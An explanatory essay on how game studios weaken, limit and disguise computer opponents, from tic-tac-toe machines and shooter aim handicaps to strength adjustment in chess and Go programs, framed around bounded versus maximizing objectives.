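# Game opponents built to be beaten: how studios limit and disguise computer players, and what this shows about bounded objectives

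## Why do studios build opponents that are meant to be beaten?

Many video games set a person against computer-controlled rivals, such as the other cars in a race, enemy soldiers, or the rulers of neighbouring empires. *Opponent AI* is the program that controls such a rival, whether it uses a dozen hand-written rules or a neural network. Artificial intelligence researchers usually consider a game-playing program better when it wins more. A commercial studio has to please its customers, and most of them want to win a fair share of the time against an opponent that seems to compete hard. Studios therefore weaken opponents, tie their strength to the player's, or give them advantages that the player lacks, and much of the skill is in doing this without spoiling the contest.

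Tic-tac-toe is a simple example of the problem. It has so few positions that a program can follow every line of play to the end and never lose. Jon-Paul Dyson points out in *To err is human, to forgive divine*, an essay from The Strong, a museum of play, that nobody can win unless the other side blunders. A person playing the perfect program can tie at best, and has little reason to play it twice.

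Some engineers built unbeatable tic-tac-toe machines. OXO, which Alexander Douglas wrote for a Cambridge University computer in 1952, followed a perfect strategy, according to *An Incomplete Timeline of "Interesting" Tic-Tac-Toe Machines* (2025). Danny Hillis helped build a machine from about 10,000 wooden parts, and wrote "It never loses" in a letter included in the Computer History Museum's catalogue entry for the *Original Tinkertoy Computer*. But some builders saw the drawback of an unbeatable opponent very early. The timeline lists a relay machine from 1949 with a switch that stopped it from playing optimally. A year later, Josef Kates showed Bertie the Brain, a four-metre-tall machine, at an exhibition in Toronto, and sat beside it turning the difficulty down for children and up for adults. According to Spacing's *Meet Bertie the Brain, the world's first arcade game, built in Toronto*,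 the comedian Danny Kaye beat it in front of a magazine photographer, but only after the difficulty was reduced several times. In 1963 a high-school student, Jeff Mattox, built a tic-tac-toe machine from hundreds of telephone relays. He realised that endless ties would bore people, so he made it play an occasional wrong move. He called this a "carrot", and the machine lost about one game in eight.

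A *maximizing agent* always picks the action it expects to score highest on its objective, and OXO behaved like one. A *bounded objective* is a goal that an agent can fully meet, or one that sets a target level, so that more is not always better. "Lose one game in eight" is a bounded objective, which a machine would miss by never losing or by losing half the time. A *handicap* limits an opponent's perception, speed, accuracy or choice of moves, but need not change its goal. An enemy soldier with slow reactions and poor aim may still be trying to hit the player as often as it can. In the case of Mattox's machine, the target of one loss in eight seems to have existed only in Mattox's head. The machine had a handicap, set at a rate he expected to produce that result.

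### "Good" AI and "fun" AI

The usual terms for this choice come from Soren Johnson, the lead designer and AI programmer of *Civilization IV*, an empire-building strategy game. When he announced a conference talk, Johnson (2008) listed "Do we even want the AI to win?" among its questions. He distinguished "good" AI, which is the player's opponent and tries to win, from "fun" AI, which is an extension of the game's design and exists for the player's sake.

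The answer depends largely on the rules. In a *symmetrical game*, such as the strategy game *StarCraft* or the fighting game *Street Fighter*, the computer and the human nominally play by the same rules toward the same goal. In an *asymmetrical game* they do not. The creatures in *Super Mario Bros.*, for example, are not trying to rescue a princess or finish levels. *AI Fallibility And The Chick Parabola* (Johnson, 2010) calls the AI in such games "simply a speed bump", which designers can raise or lower until the challenge is right. Players don't much mind that the characters in an asymmetrical action game lose. In an interview, GamesRadar's *CIVilized conversation with Soren Johnson*, Johnson said that what matters is whether these characters act like people, such as whether they run away when they are scared or get stuck on the furniture.

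Johnson's *Playing to Lose*, a reconstructed recording of the 2008 talk, places *Civilization* somewhere between the two extremes. He explained why in *AI and Designers Discussion*, an email exchange with other developers. A symmetrical strategy game should still challenge people who have mastered its systems, so the computer has to be able to use every option in the game, because a strategy is good or bad only relative to what rivals do. If the computer never builds submarines, the player has no reason to build the cruisers that can detect them. But a human rival will betray an ally whenever it is advantageous, and Johnson knew from working on the series that players did not want this from the computer. The program therefore had to be able to play the whole game, but less ruthlessly than a person would.

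Kevin Dill, who worked on the strategy game *Kohan 2*, argues that game AI has a single purpose, to let developers create a compelling experience for the player, and that any technique that does so is legitimate. *What is Game AI?* (Dill, 2013), the opening chapter of a handbook for programmers, starts from a textbook-style definition of an intelligent agent as something that senses its surroundings and "takes actions that maximize its chances of success". Dill accepts this as a fair description of most university research but rejects it for games. He compares game AI to film animation, where audiences love Wile E. Coyote, the cartoon predator whose traps always catch him, even though he does roughly the opposite of maximizing his chances.

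Dill illustrates the point with the first *Warcraft*, a strategy game from 1994, in a story that he confirmed with Bob Fitch, the AI lead for the studio's strategy games. The computer opponent waited for a fixed time and then began to create attackers just out of the player's sight, without using any resources. It kept creating them until the player's defences had almost given way, then stopped so that the player could defeat the survivors and win. Strong and weak players alike got a desperate battle followed by a victory. This is a fairly pure example of a bounded objective, because the program aimed to leave the player "nearly overwhelmed", and going further would have ruined the effect. A maximizing agent with the same ability to create soldiers would have defeated every player. Dill adds that the trick works only on players who do not know about it, because "nobody likes being patronized".

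Dill's principle allows for both "fun" AI and "good" AI. If players want a hard match against an equal, the studio should build the strongest opponent it can. That makes the principle difficult to disagree with, but the studio still has to find out which experience its players want and then get a program to deliver it.

### Too strong in one game, too weak in another

In action games, the program starts with abilities that no person has. The program controlling an enemy soldier in a shooter can read the player's exact position from memory, even in a dark room, work out the angle of a perfect shot with a little arithmetic, and fire the instant the player steps into view. As Steven Poole observes in his book *Trigger Happy*, a computer should therefore beat a human every time at anything that requires quick, accurate responses, and studios have to reduce its skills to imitate human failings.

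The programmer Kartones, in *Good AI, but always Fun AI*, recalls fan-made bots (computer-controlled stand-ins for human players) for the shooter *Quake*. At the highest setting they never missed, dodged every rocket and knew where all the health kits were. He writes that they destroyed the fun and were no use for practice either. A developer writing in Tuts+'s *Making AI Fun* gives a reason practice fails: against perfect reflexes, people stop learning to play well and start looking for a flaw in the algorithm that gives them easy kills.

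Even sensible tactics can make an enemy less fun to fight. Alex Hutchinson, a creative director at EA Montreal, complained in the email exchange with Johnson that his engineers wanted enemies to use cover properly, never expose themselves, and sprint to a new position when the player flanked them. He wanted a flanked enemy to look shocked and then get shot. He explained, "If he flees and I miss him, I am no longer having fun."

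Large strategy games posed the reverse problem. Tara Teich, who spent about five years programming opponents for real-time strategy games, told the same group that she always made the AI as strong as she could, because it still would not match a human. She then weakened it on the easy levels and gave it advantages on the hard ones. Johnson lists what such programs did badly: judging trust and betrayal, investing for the long term, fighting on several fronts, and avoiding traps that any person would see. Dill adds that programs had trouble keeping track of enemy units that moved out of sight. A person remembers such a unit, guesses where it went, and has some idea whether a similar unit that turns up later is the same one. In *Kohan 2* his team avoided the problem by giving the computer player a rough measure of the enemy strength in each area.

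Players may take a while to notice a weak opponent. The journalist Tom Chick described this pattern in 2009 after playing *Empire: Total War*, and it is now called the Chick Parabola. Chick disliked the game while it confused him, liked it more as he learned it, and lost interest once he saw that the AI could not play. For example, the AI could not invade by sea because it failed to bring its armies and ships together in the same place at the same time, so a player who knew this could leave the coast undefended and ignore England's troops.

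Johnson argues that giving the computer extra resources, as *Civilization* does with discounts that grow with the difficulty level, cannot fix a part of the game that the computer is unable to use at all. If the computer playing England cannot manage a landing by sea, more money will not change that. He prefers to change the rules, and his example is *Rise of Nations*, in which soldiers who reach the shore turn into boats, cross the water and turn back into soldiers. Neither the computer nor the player has to build or escort transport ships, and quite a few players did not miss doing so.

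These accounts of weak strategy programs date from about 2009 to 2013 and describe what a studio could build and ship at the time, not the limits of what computers can do. A strategy game has the same problem as an action game once its program is strong enough. By early 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the European champion Fan Hui in five straight games of Go, and he said it was like playing against a wall. In *Cleverness isn't everything for a gaming artificial intelligence*, Heaven (2016) takes his remark as a warning for game designers. Dyson, a fairly good chess player, dislikes playing computers because most chess programs no longer make obvious mistakes.

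The same game can have both problems at once, for different players. The team behind *Infected*, a computer board game, found that its rather poor AI still easily beat newcomers, who then gave up. After several revisions failed to help, the team replaced the AI on the first level with random moves. This "massively improved player retention", according to the Tuts+ article, though a few people still lost. The article gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. The team used the serious AI at higher levels, for players who had learned enough to need a stronger opponent.

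### Why nobody can simply program "fun"

Studios could in principle build a maximizing agent whose objective is the player's fun. They would need a function that scores each action open to the agent, so that it can pick the action with the highest score. Dill doubts that anyone can write this function for "fun" or "excitement", because designers describe the experience they want in loose human language, and a programmer has to turn that into arithmetic over positions, health and ammunition. He also worries about control, because a designer can adjust a rule that works badly, but it is much harder to make a program that has learned its own way to a high score do what the designer intended. Some games, such as horror games, do not aim at fun at all.

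A further obstacle is that fun occurs in the player, while the program has access only to the board and the controller. The designer Raph Koster would like computers to tell him whether a game is good. His *Depth and Design* (2018) treats "fun" as only a first approximation of a game's quality and says it is best understood as a psychological response.

Studios therefore give their opponents narrower jobs. Lecture slides from the University of Michigan list one for each genre: cars keep the race close, shooter enemies "die lots, win little", and generals manage the pacing. To check whether players enjoy the result, developers rely on things they can count or ask players about.

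The simplest measure is the win rate, the share of games that the player wins, but it leaves out how the player won them. In *Writing Interesting AI*, Mitchell describes a program that plays a winning move if it has one, otherwise blocks the opponent's winning move, and otherwise moves at random. A player can beat it by setting up a fork, two winning threats at once, because it can block only one of them. If someone beat this program one time in eight, the win rate would be the same as against Mattox's relay machine, but that machine gave its losses away, while a fork is the player's own plan. Mick West, a co-founder of the studio Neversoft, accepts that the computer has to throw the game and asks that it do so "in a way that feels good". Players should believe that their opponent "was really trying to beat them", in words quoted by Game Developer's *Bonus Feature* (2009).

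Closeness of score is another measure, and a natural one for races and sports, but it doesn't capture whether players believe the close finish was genuine. Johnson (2009) writes in *GD Column 7* that when racing games visibly slow the leading cars and speed up the stragglers, winners feel less accomplishment and losers become suspicious.

Studios can also survey players after a test session, but players often cannot tell which part of the game they are judging. Hutchinson had watched testers complain about bad AI on a level where the fault was a missing animation. Josh Mosqueira, a creative director at Ubisoft Montreal, told Johnson's group about the opposite mistake. Early players of *Company of Heroes* found its soldiers chaotic. After the team recorded about 20,000 lines of shouted speech, players began to admire how the squads covered one another, although the system that moved them had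 not changed.

The remaining measures are playing time and the share of players who come back, both of which a studio can log without asking players anything. Neither shows whether someone is enjoying the game or merely finds it hard to stop.

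## How do action games hold their enemies back?

Enemies in an action game usually have to look dangerous and then lose, so programmers take away some of the controlling program's information, speed or precision. In *Artificial Intelligence and Computer Games*, their University of Michigan lecture slides, Laird and Jamin describe such a program as a loop that senses, thinks and acts. A programmer can put a handicap at any point in the loop, and most of the common ones are easy to write. The difficulty is that players judge an enemy by what they can see of it, and they often mistake a handicap for stupidity or luck for skill.

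### Sight, hearing and memory

The program controlling an enemy could look up the player's position at any moment, but a sight model makes it check first whether the enemy could see the player. The player must be close enough and inside a cone in front of the enemy's face, with no wall on the straight line between them. If any check fails, the program doesn't get the position, so the player can creep up from behind. Hearing models are usually cruder and register any noise that is near enough. Laird and Duchi's *Creating Human-like Synthetic Characters with Multiple Skill Levels* describes a bot with senses of this kind, built for the shooter *Quake II*.

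In *Halo* (2001), a lone soldier fights an alliance of alien species. Butcher and Griesemer, who helped build the game's AI at the studio Bungie, summed up their policy as "No cheating" in a talk called *The Illusion of Intelligence*. Their rule of thumb was that an enemy should not see, know or do anything that the player couldn't. They allowed exceptions, such as enemies that jump higher than the player, as long as players could recognise the ability and predict its limits.

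A game's model of what enemies can see can be unrealistic and still work well. In *Thief*, a game about sneaking past guards, the player is hard to see in the dark. In *AI Follies*, Young recalls crouching in a dark doorway with a brightly lit room behind him. A real guard would have seen a perfect silhouette, but the game's guard did not react. Players learned to trust an on-screen gem that showed how visible they were over their own common sense.

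After losing sight of the player, an enemy acts on what it remembers. Bungie decided against giving each character a complete model of the world. Characters remembered only nearby and crucial objects, and the player could fool them. Kumar (2008), in *In-Depth*, reports a lecture by Damian Isla, who worked on the AI of the *Halo* series. Isla explained that if the player moves away stealthily, the enemy keeps assuming that the player is in the last known place. Each enemy has a model of its target, he said, and "that model can be wrong". He considered this a good mistake, unlike bad ones such as walking into walls. The enemy's tactics may be sensible, but it attacks the wrong spot because its information is old, as a person might, and the player gets to feel clever.

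### Reaction time and aim

Once an enemy has passed the sight test, the program could make it fire at once. The simplest way to prevent this is a timer that starts when the player comes into view and blocks any shot until it runs out. In *Agent Reaction Time*, a chapter for game programmers, Rabin suggests a delay of 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, possibly longer depending on the situation. A guard who is already aiming at a doorway needs less time than one who has to recognise an intruder and choose what to do.

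In a 2001 pilot study, Laird and Duchi tested how slower decisions affected their *Quake* bot's performance. The bot played the same expert for three minutes at each of five decision speeds, and they counted the kills on both sides. Judges then watched videotapes recorded from the bot's point of view, mixed with tapes of five people who had played the same expert. Three judges saw each tape and rated the player's skill and humanness from 1 to 10.

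| Time per decision | Bot's kills per kill by the expert | Judged skill | Judged humanness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 seconds | 0 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| 0.25 seconds | 0.23 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 0.1 seconds | 0.63 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 0.05 seconds | 0.71 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| As fast as possible (about 0.025 seconds) | 0.93 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

The bot played worse each time it was slowed down, but the judges rated the version that took a tenth of a second highest for both skill and humanness. At the two slowest settings, the bot could not avoid crashing into walls. The smaller gaps in the table mean little, because the fastest bot's score ranged from 0.6 to 1.2 across four games against the expert.

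Laird and Duchi also varied the bot's aim. The best version fired at the point where a moving target would be when the shot arrived, using distance and speed readings that no person has. A weaker version fired at the target's current position, as they expected most people to do. The weaker aim cut the bot's kill ratio from 0.93 to 0.56 and raised its humanness rating from 5.0 to 6.7. A third version, which they expected to aim worse than a person, never killed the expert but still got 6.7 for humanness. With so few judges this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a studio can make an enemy much less accurate before it stops looking human. More recently, Farhang, Mulcahy and colleagues, in *Humanlike Behavior*, trained a neural network on recordings of people aiming, so that a bot can copy players of different skill.

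A much simpler method for a commercial game is to calculate the perfect shot and then turn it by a random angle. At 20 metres, an error of five degrees sends a bullet about 1.75 metres wide, while one degree sends it only 35 centimetres wide, which may still hit. The shooter *Half-Life* used a spread of up to 40 degrees. That example comes from Lars Lidén's list of eleven "ways to be stupid", which Laird and Jamin reproduce in their slides. Lidén's chapter *Artificial Stupidity* (2004) is a standard reference on the subject. He favours horrible aim because it lets a studio use heavy gunfire to keep players tense and moving without killing them.

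The error can also shrink as a fight goes on. The best-known case is the shooter *BioShock*, whose developers have given two versions of how it works. In 2017 the designer Jennifer Scheurle asked other developers on Twitter which mechanics they had hidden from players. Ken Levine, the creator of *BioShock*, answered that an enemy's first shots always missed, so that no damage came without warning. He added "think it got fully implemented", in a tweet reprinted in Game Developer's *Tricks of the trade devs reveal how their games fool players* (2017). The game's AI designer then corrected him, saying that enemies start out extremely inaccurate and become quite accurate the longer they fight, according to PC Gamer's *Enemies in Spec Ops*, a report on a talk Scheurle gave in 2018.

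These designs work differently, though players would have trouble telling them apart. With a shrinking error, the first shot will almost certainly miss but might hit. A deliberate miss cannot hit, because the program is set to miss before it picks a direction. The program can also choose where the bullet goes. Young recommends near misses with visible tracer rounds, so that players feel they are running through a hail of bullets.

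In many shooters, enemies are much more likely to miss when they are outside the player's view, so their shots serve as a warning, according to Film Stories' *Game AI*. *BioShock 2* uses a similar trick for enemies that fight at close range. Its director, Jordan Thomas, said in a Twitter thread reported by Kotaku that the Big Daddies, giants with a drill for an arm, move more slowly when the player is facing away.

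### How many enemies may attack at once

A handicap that works for one enemy may fail for a group. If ten enemies fire together and each hits one time in five, the player takes two hits on average, but about one volley in eight will bring four or more. Ocio Barriales, in *Using Your Combat AI Accuracy to Balance Difficulty*, calls these sudden jumps "damage spikes" and warns that they make a fight hard to balance. Making everyone's aim worse would reduce the spikes but leave a lone enemy almost harmless.

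Action games can also limit how many enemies attack at once. Lidén calls this attacking "kung-fu" style, presumably after films in which a crowd of villains fights the hero one or two at a time. Only a couple of enemies should attack, while the rest look busy by reloading or changing position. The programmer Tom Forsyth tweeted that the original *Half-Life* worked this way. If the player faced more than two enemies, only two attacked, while the others ran to random places and falsely shouted things like "flanking". Forsyth did not say how he knew this, so his tweet is weaker evidence than a statement from the game's team.

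Under a fixed limit of two attackers, a giant counts the same as a rat. Michael Dawe described a more flexible system in a 2013 chapter of the handbook Game AI Pro. Every creature has a weight, every character has a capacity, and the total weight of the creatures attacking a character must be less than that capacity. With a capacity of ten, a giant of weight eight leaves room for one small animal but not for a second giant. Attacks have their own weights and a separate capacity, so several creatures can surround the player without all using their strongest attacks at once.

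In *Hellblade: Senua's Sacrifice*, a game about a warrior's journey through a Norse underworld, a ticket system determines which attacks enemies use and when, and a timer keeps those behind the player from striking too soon. The enemy that the player is targeting may break out of its usual cycle of animations, which makes the duel look more desperate. *Appreciating the magic (and power) of hidden game mechanics* (Wawro, 2018) describes the talk in which Scheurle showed a screenshot of the code that manages these enemies, which the game's developers had given her.

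*Halo* limits how many enemies attack at once by giving each one a territory to occupy. Isla explained that a player who opens fire at one end of a room therefore knows that not every enemy in the room will charge. Players can see this limit, unlike the attack tickets in *Hellblade*, and Isla wanted them to use it in their plans.

### Secret help for the player

A game can also produce a narrow victory by strengthening the player through a *hidden advantage*, a benefit to one side that the game does not tell the player about. Paul Hellquist, the creative director of *BioShock*, told Scheurle that a player about to lose the last point of health instead became invulnerable for one or two seconds. The aim was to create more "barely survived" moments. PC Gamer gives a slightly different version, in which a shot that would otherwise kill the player leaves them with one percent of health, but the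 next bullet in a burst will probably kill them.

Other studios do similar things with the last of a player's health or ammunition. Scheurle, who made neither game, gave the example that *Assassin's Creed* and *Doom* make the last piece of health worth more than the rest. Ashraf Ismail, a game director on *Assassin's Creed*, described to her a related trick in which the final block of health grows back faster in combat than any other. One of the developers of *System Shock* tweeted that "we made your last bullet do double damage", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Developers share their hidden mechanics on Twitter* (2017).

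The example from *Gears of War* was the most disputed because the help affected matches between people. By Scheurle's account, the developers realised that about 90 percent of newcomers would never return to multiplayer if they got no kills in their first few matches. They secretly gave newcomers extra damage, then reduced it after a couple of kills. Some people were angry because every kill a newcomer gets this way is a death for another player. Defenders replied that experienced players already had an advantage because they knew the maps and controls.

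These statements are good evidence of what the developers meant to do, but less reliable about what the finished games did, as Levine's tweet shows. None of them comes with a test of whether the trick improved anyone's experience. At least one idea was dropped during development. Rick Lesley, a designer on *Shadow of Mordor*, at first gave health back to enemy captains during duels, because a skilled player could end the fight in seconds. Kotaku reports that the finished game used dramatic introductions and cinematic flourishes instead, since players who noticed the extra health might have felt cheated.

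### Mistakes that a good player might make

Random errors are easy to program, but players may not recognize them as errors. In *Intelligent Mistakes*, West (2009) describes learning this from his first commercial game, *Steve Davis World Snooker*. In snooker, as in pool, a good player pots a ball and leaves the white ball well placed for the next shot. West's program only tried to pot the most valuable ball it could. For the easy mode, he added a random error to the angle.

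The client complained that the AI played too well. West was puzzled, made the expert mode less accurate, got a complaint about that, and changed it back. The client finally visited the office and explained that the trouble was in the easy mode. The client didn't mind that the computer missed plenty of shots, but thought its positional play was too good because it kept leaving the white ball somewhere convenient. In fact, the program did not plan where the white ball would stop.

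According to West, people assume a computer opponent thinks as they do, so when the ball ends up in a good place, they believe the computer meant to put it there. The program could also pot a ball from almost anywhere, which made almost every position look like a good one. Similarly, a lucky call in poker can make players think a fair program is cheating. West thinks giving the program less time to calculate is no better, because it then makes blunders that no person would.

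West recommends more calculation instead. In his poker game, both strong and weak computer opponents simulated tens of thousands of hands to estimate their chances. The weak ones then departed from the best play, for instance by folding a decent hand when the human bet heavily, or by calling when the odds did not justify it. He described this as "figuring out what you should do, and then not doing it", as long as the result does not look stupid. A snooker program on the same principle would narrowly miss its pot and leave the white ball where the human has an attractive shot. An alien in a shooter would leave cover when the player is close enough to hit it, rather than at random.

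Lidén likewise wants designers to plan an enemy's weaknesses, because an accidental weakness reminds players that they are fighting a program. An enemy might stop moving before it attacks, or react slowly when the player surprises it from behind. The Hunter, a large enemy in *Halo*, takes a long time to recover after a missed punch, which gives the player a chance to get around it.

In the military shooter *Spec Ops: The Line*, nearby enemies run when the player throws a grenade, but the program keeps them inside the blast radius so that the explosion still hurts them. To the player, they seem to have reacted sensibly but too late. Lidén suggests a similar fix for enemies who cannot find a way out. They look broken if they shuffle about looking for an exit, so the program should detect the problem and have them crouch with their hands over their heads.

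West and Lidén argue from experience, and neither tested random mistakes against planned ones on separate groups of players. Bungie did collect some figures on how players judge an enemy.

### What *Halo*'s testers noticed

While making *Halo*, Bungie ran *playtests*, sessions in which a studio watches people play an unfinished game. Each session had between 25 and 35 testers who weren't hardcore gamers and had never played *Halo*. The designers had to watch them play for an hour in a lab, and the testers then filled in a survey. In one early session, more than half the testers asked if they could stop and go home.

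Butcher and Griesemer showed the results of two playtests, one with weak enemies and one with tough enemies.

| Testers' answer | Weak enemies | Tough enemies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too hard | 12% | 7% |
| About right | 52% | 92% |
| Too easy | 36% | 0% |
| Very intelligent | 8% | 43% |
| Somewhat intelligent | 72% | 57% |
| Not intelligent | 20% | 0% |

They summed this up as "Tougher = Smarter". The likely reason is "lifespan", which the same slide mentions. An enemy that dies at once has no time to take cover, call out or retreat, however well the programmers wrote those behaviours. Testers may also have rated the AI more highly because they enjoyed the better-balanced fight.

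The groups were small. If both were the usual size, 8 percent is two or three people and 43 percent is between 11 and 15. Chance can't easily explain a gap that large, but the drop in "too hard" from 12 to 7 percent could come from one or two testers. The result still gives studios a reason to choose handicaps carefully. Making an enemy easier to kill seems to make it look stupid, while giving it bad aim or limiting how many enemies attack at once leaves it alive long enough to impress players.

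A reaction delay caused a similar problem. In early versions of *Halo*, enemies paused briefly between seeing the player and recognising a threat. Bungie intended the pause to let players strike first, or retreat if the fight looked too hard. Testers thought it was a bug and said it made the AI look dumb, so the team removed it from every character.

Yet the same players overlooked things that Bungie wanted them to see. Grunts, the small and cowardly aliens, run away when one of their leaders, an Elite, dies. At first nobody noticed, so the team kept adding clues until every Grunt ran every time, screaming and waving its arms over its head, and half the time one of them would shout "Leader Dead, Run Away!" The designers still estimated that less than a third of players connected the retreat to the Elite's death.

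Players sometimes gave the AI too much credit. Until something proved them wrong, they assumed that enemies standing near an important switch were guarding it. Bungie mostly faked this kind of strategy. Like West's client, the players inferred a purpose from where things happened to be. When an enemy just stared at them, they saw no obvious purpose, so the pause looked like a fault.

Lidén's list suggests that an enemy should never shoot as soon as it sees the player. It should do something else first, such as run for cover or look for a good firing position. This gives the player the same extra second while the enemy appears to be doing something useful.

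Wu (2007), in *Teaming Up with Halo's AI*, a post on a *Halo* fan site, noted that Bungie brought the pause back in *Halo 3* for the Jackal snipers, which had been among the most frustrating enemies in *Halo 2*. Wu thought it made fighting them far more enjoyable. Snipers shoot from so far away that players may hardly see them pause.

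## How can a superhuman player be made to play at a weaker level?

Chess and Go give a programmer fewer ways to handicap a computer player than a shooter does. Both players see the whole board and take turns, so keen sight and quick reactions give no advantage, and the programmer has to limit how the program chooses its moves. The limit also has to be large. Stockfish, a free chess program, plays so far above human level that nobody can measure the gap properly, because, according to Stockfish's *Frequently Asked Questions*, no person could win or draw enough games against it.

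Chess players measure strength with *Elo ratings*, which predict results only from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 percent against them, and one rated 400 above should score about 91 percent. Human ratings run from roughly 500 to 3,000. Ideally, a studio could pick any rating in that range and get an opponent that wins as often as a person with that rating and plays like one.

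### Searching less

A chess program tries its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies and so on. It scores the positions it reaches, then works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move. Programmers measure the depth of this search in half-moves, one for each move by either side. The obvious way to weaken the program is to stop the search earlier.

A program with a limited search depth misses very little within that depth, but it doesn't examine anything beyond it. Suppose a simple program looks three half-moves ahead: its own move, the reply, and its next move. If that last move captures a pawn with the queen, the program counts the pawn as a gain even if the opponent can then take the queen. Good programs have extra rules for this trap, but longer traps still work. A human beginner has no such sharp cutoff, and may follow a forced sequence for five moves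 while missing a simple capture on the other side of the board.

Modern programs also search unevenly. At great depths, Stockfish considers an average of about 1.5 moves per turn, out of the 20 to 40 that are usually legal. Its developers say this is why it misses some short checkmates that a simpler program would find sooner. Halving its search depth therefore doesn't halve how far it searches along every line of play.

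Strong Go programs use *Monte Carlo tree search*. The program runs many simulations, each following a line of moves from the current position. It favours moves that have done well so far or that its neural network rates highly, but also tries some it has hardly explored. At the end of the line, the network estimates the chance of winning, and the program adds that estimate to the record of every move along the way. The program visits good moves more and more often, and finally plays the one it has visited most.

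A programmer can weaken a Go program by cutting the number of simulations, but *On Strength Adjustment for MCTS-Based Programs* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) explains why this works badly. Its example is the ladder, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board. Beginners learn it early, but a program often needs search to handle it properly. Below a certain number of simulations, the program's strength drops catastrophically. Training a separate network for each level avoids this, but Go has so many levels that it takes a lot of time and testing.

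### Choosing at random among good moves

Another method lets the program search normally and weakens it only when it picks a move. The program gives every move a value $v_i$, then draws one at random with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}}$$

The number $T$ is called the *temperature*. When $T$ is near zero, the program almost always plays the best move. As $T$ rises, the moves' probabilities get closer together, until the program picks any legal move with equal chance.

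Suppose that three moves would give the program a 0.60, 0.50 and 0.20 probability of winning. The last is a blunder.

| Probability of winning | Chosen at T = 0.1 | Chosen at T = 0.5 | Chosen at T = 0.5, bad moves barred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 72% | 44% | 55% |
| 0.50 | 27% | 36% | 45% |
| 0.20 | 1% | 20% | 0% |

With a roughly one percent chance of a blunder each time, a program that faced this choice 40 times in a game would have about a 41 percent chance of blundering at least once. At the higher temperature, it would blunder about eight times.

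The last column adds a rule that bars any move whose winning probability is more than 0.15 below that of the best move. The program still plays the second-best move nearly half the time, but it never blunders. The rule also limits how weak the program can get. At T = 0.5, it raises the average winning probability of the chosen move from 0.48 to about 0.55. No temperature can push the average below 0.55, because at worst the program chooses equally often between the two remaining moves, which have winning probabilities of 0.60 and 0.50.

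Wu and colleagues used the same idea, but with visit counts instead of winning probabilities. The program first discards every move with less than a tenth as many visits as the most visited move. It then chooses among the rest, with each move's probability proportional to $N_i^z$, where $N_i$ is the number of times the search visited the move. A high $z$ favours the most visited moves, a $z$ of zero makes all the remaining moves equally likely, and a negative $z$ favours the least visited.

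If three moves have 1,000, 400 and 50 visits, then at $z = -2$ without the filter, the program would play the third move 98 percent of the time, although the search had almost ruled it out. The filter removes that move, so the program plays the second move 86 percent of the time and the best one 14 percent. Earlier researchers had suggested keeping a fixed number of top moves. Wu and colleagues objected that if a position has only one good move, the others kept would be disastrous.

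The test used ELF OpenGo, a superhuman Go program, with one second per move and 250 games at each setting. Against the version with $z = 0$, the program won 94 percent of its games at $z = 2$ and 12 percent at $z = -2$. Its strength fell almost linearly between these settings, by about 830 Elo points, so an operator could choose a rating and find the matching setting. A much stricter filter left an average of 1.4 moves to choose from, and changing $z$ then made little difference.

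Go ratings span about 3,000 points from beginners to professionals, so even 830 points is a small part of the range. The team estimated that ELF at its weakest was still rated about 3,300. To reach ordinary players, they also applied the method to three weaker programs and tested the two weakest against amateurs online. The filter keeps the mistakes sensible, but a program that never makes a terrible move is too strong for a beginner who makes several.

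A studio still has to find the right setting for each customer. Wu and colleagues lowered $z$ a little after every win and raised it after every loss. Without this adjustment, the program had won between 6 and 88 percent of its games against five opponents of different strengths. With it, the program won between 43 and 55 percent over 100 games against each. These opponents were versions of the same program, so unlike people, they didn't tire or learn between games.

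### Stockfish's skill setting

Stockfish combines a shallow search with random choice. Players set a skill level from 0 to 20, or an Elo rating that the program converts into a level. The program picks its move when the search reaches a depth of one plus the level, so it looks one half-move ahead at level 0 and eleven at level 10. It takes at least four candidate moves, adds two bonuses to each move's score, and plays the move with the highest total.

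In Stockfish's 2025 source code, the formula for weakening play adds two bonuses to each candidate move's score. The first is a share of the gap between that score and the best move's score, 94 percent at level 0 and 78 percent at level 10. The second is random and always less than the value of a pawn. At level 10, a move more than about three and a half pawns worse than the best one therefore can't be chosen. At level 0, the limit is almost fifteen pawns, more than a queen is worth.

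The fixed list of four candidate moves has the weakness that Wu and colleagues described. If the opponent attacks the queen and only one move saves it, the other three candidates may all lose the queen. At level 0, the program will sometimes play one of those three. A few moves later, it may choose well in a position that would puzzle a club player.

Uri Blass, a regular on a computer chess forum, watched Stockfish play beginners at level 2 on the free chess site Lichess. In *How does stockfish level 2 work in lichess?*, he reports that it missed a checkmate in one move, apparently at random, and later lost the game. The miss may not have been random. Lichess has run its lowest levels at skill settings below zero, and if the same formula applies there, the first bonus becomes larger than the gap itself. The program would then favor the worse moves on its list, and could pass over a checkmate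 for that reason alone.

### Why random mistakes don't look human

A move's value reflects how much a mistake lowers the chance of winning, not how hard the mistake is to see. A player can lose a queen by leaving it where a pawn can take it, or by falling into a trap that takes seven moves to work. If both moves lower the chance of winning from 0.60 to 0.20, the temperature formula chooses them equally often. A weak human notices the pawn most of the time but falls into the trap nearly every time.

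Between its blunders, the randomly weakened program still plays moves that no weak player would find. People who lose to it may feel lucky to have lasted that long, and those who win may feel that it let them. In *Strength Estimation and Human-Like Strength Adjustment in Games*, Chen, Shih and Wu (2025) attribute the problem to tuning methods, most of which aim for a win rate of about 50 percent against players of a given strength and ignore how those players behave.

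The mistakes also don't follow from any plan. A temperature rule makes a new random draw on every turn, so a program can begin an attack, abandon it and return to it two moves later. People make plans, and their earlier moves reveal some of those plans. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, found that a model predicts a person's next move considerably better when it sees the seven previous positions as well as the current one.

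### Copying people at a given rating

A studio that wants a program to make human mistakes can train it on games between people, as researchers did with Maia, a family of chess models from 2020. Maia's network resembles the one in AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess and Go program, but Maia learns to predict the move that a person played from a given position in a real game, whether the move was good or bad. The researchers trained a separate model for each band of player ratings.

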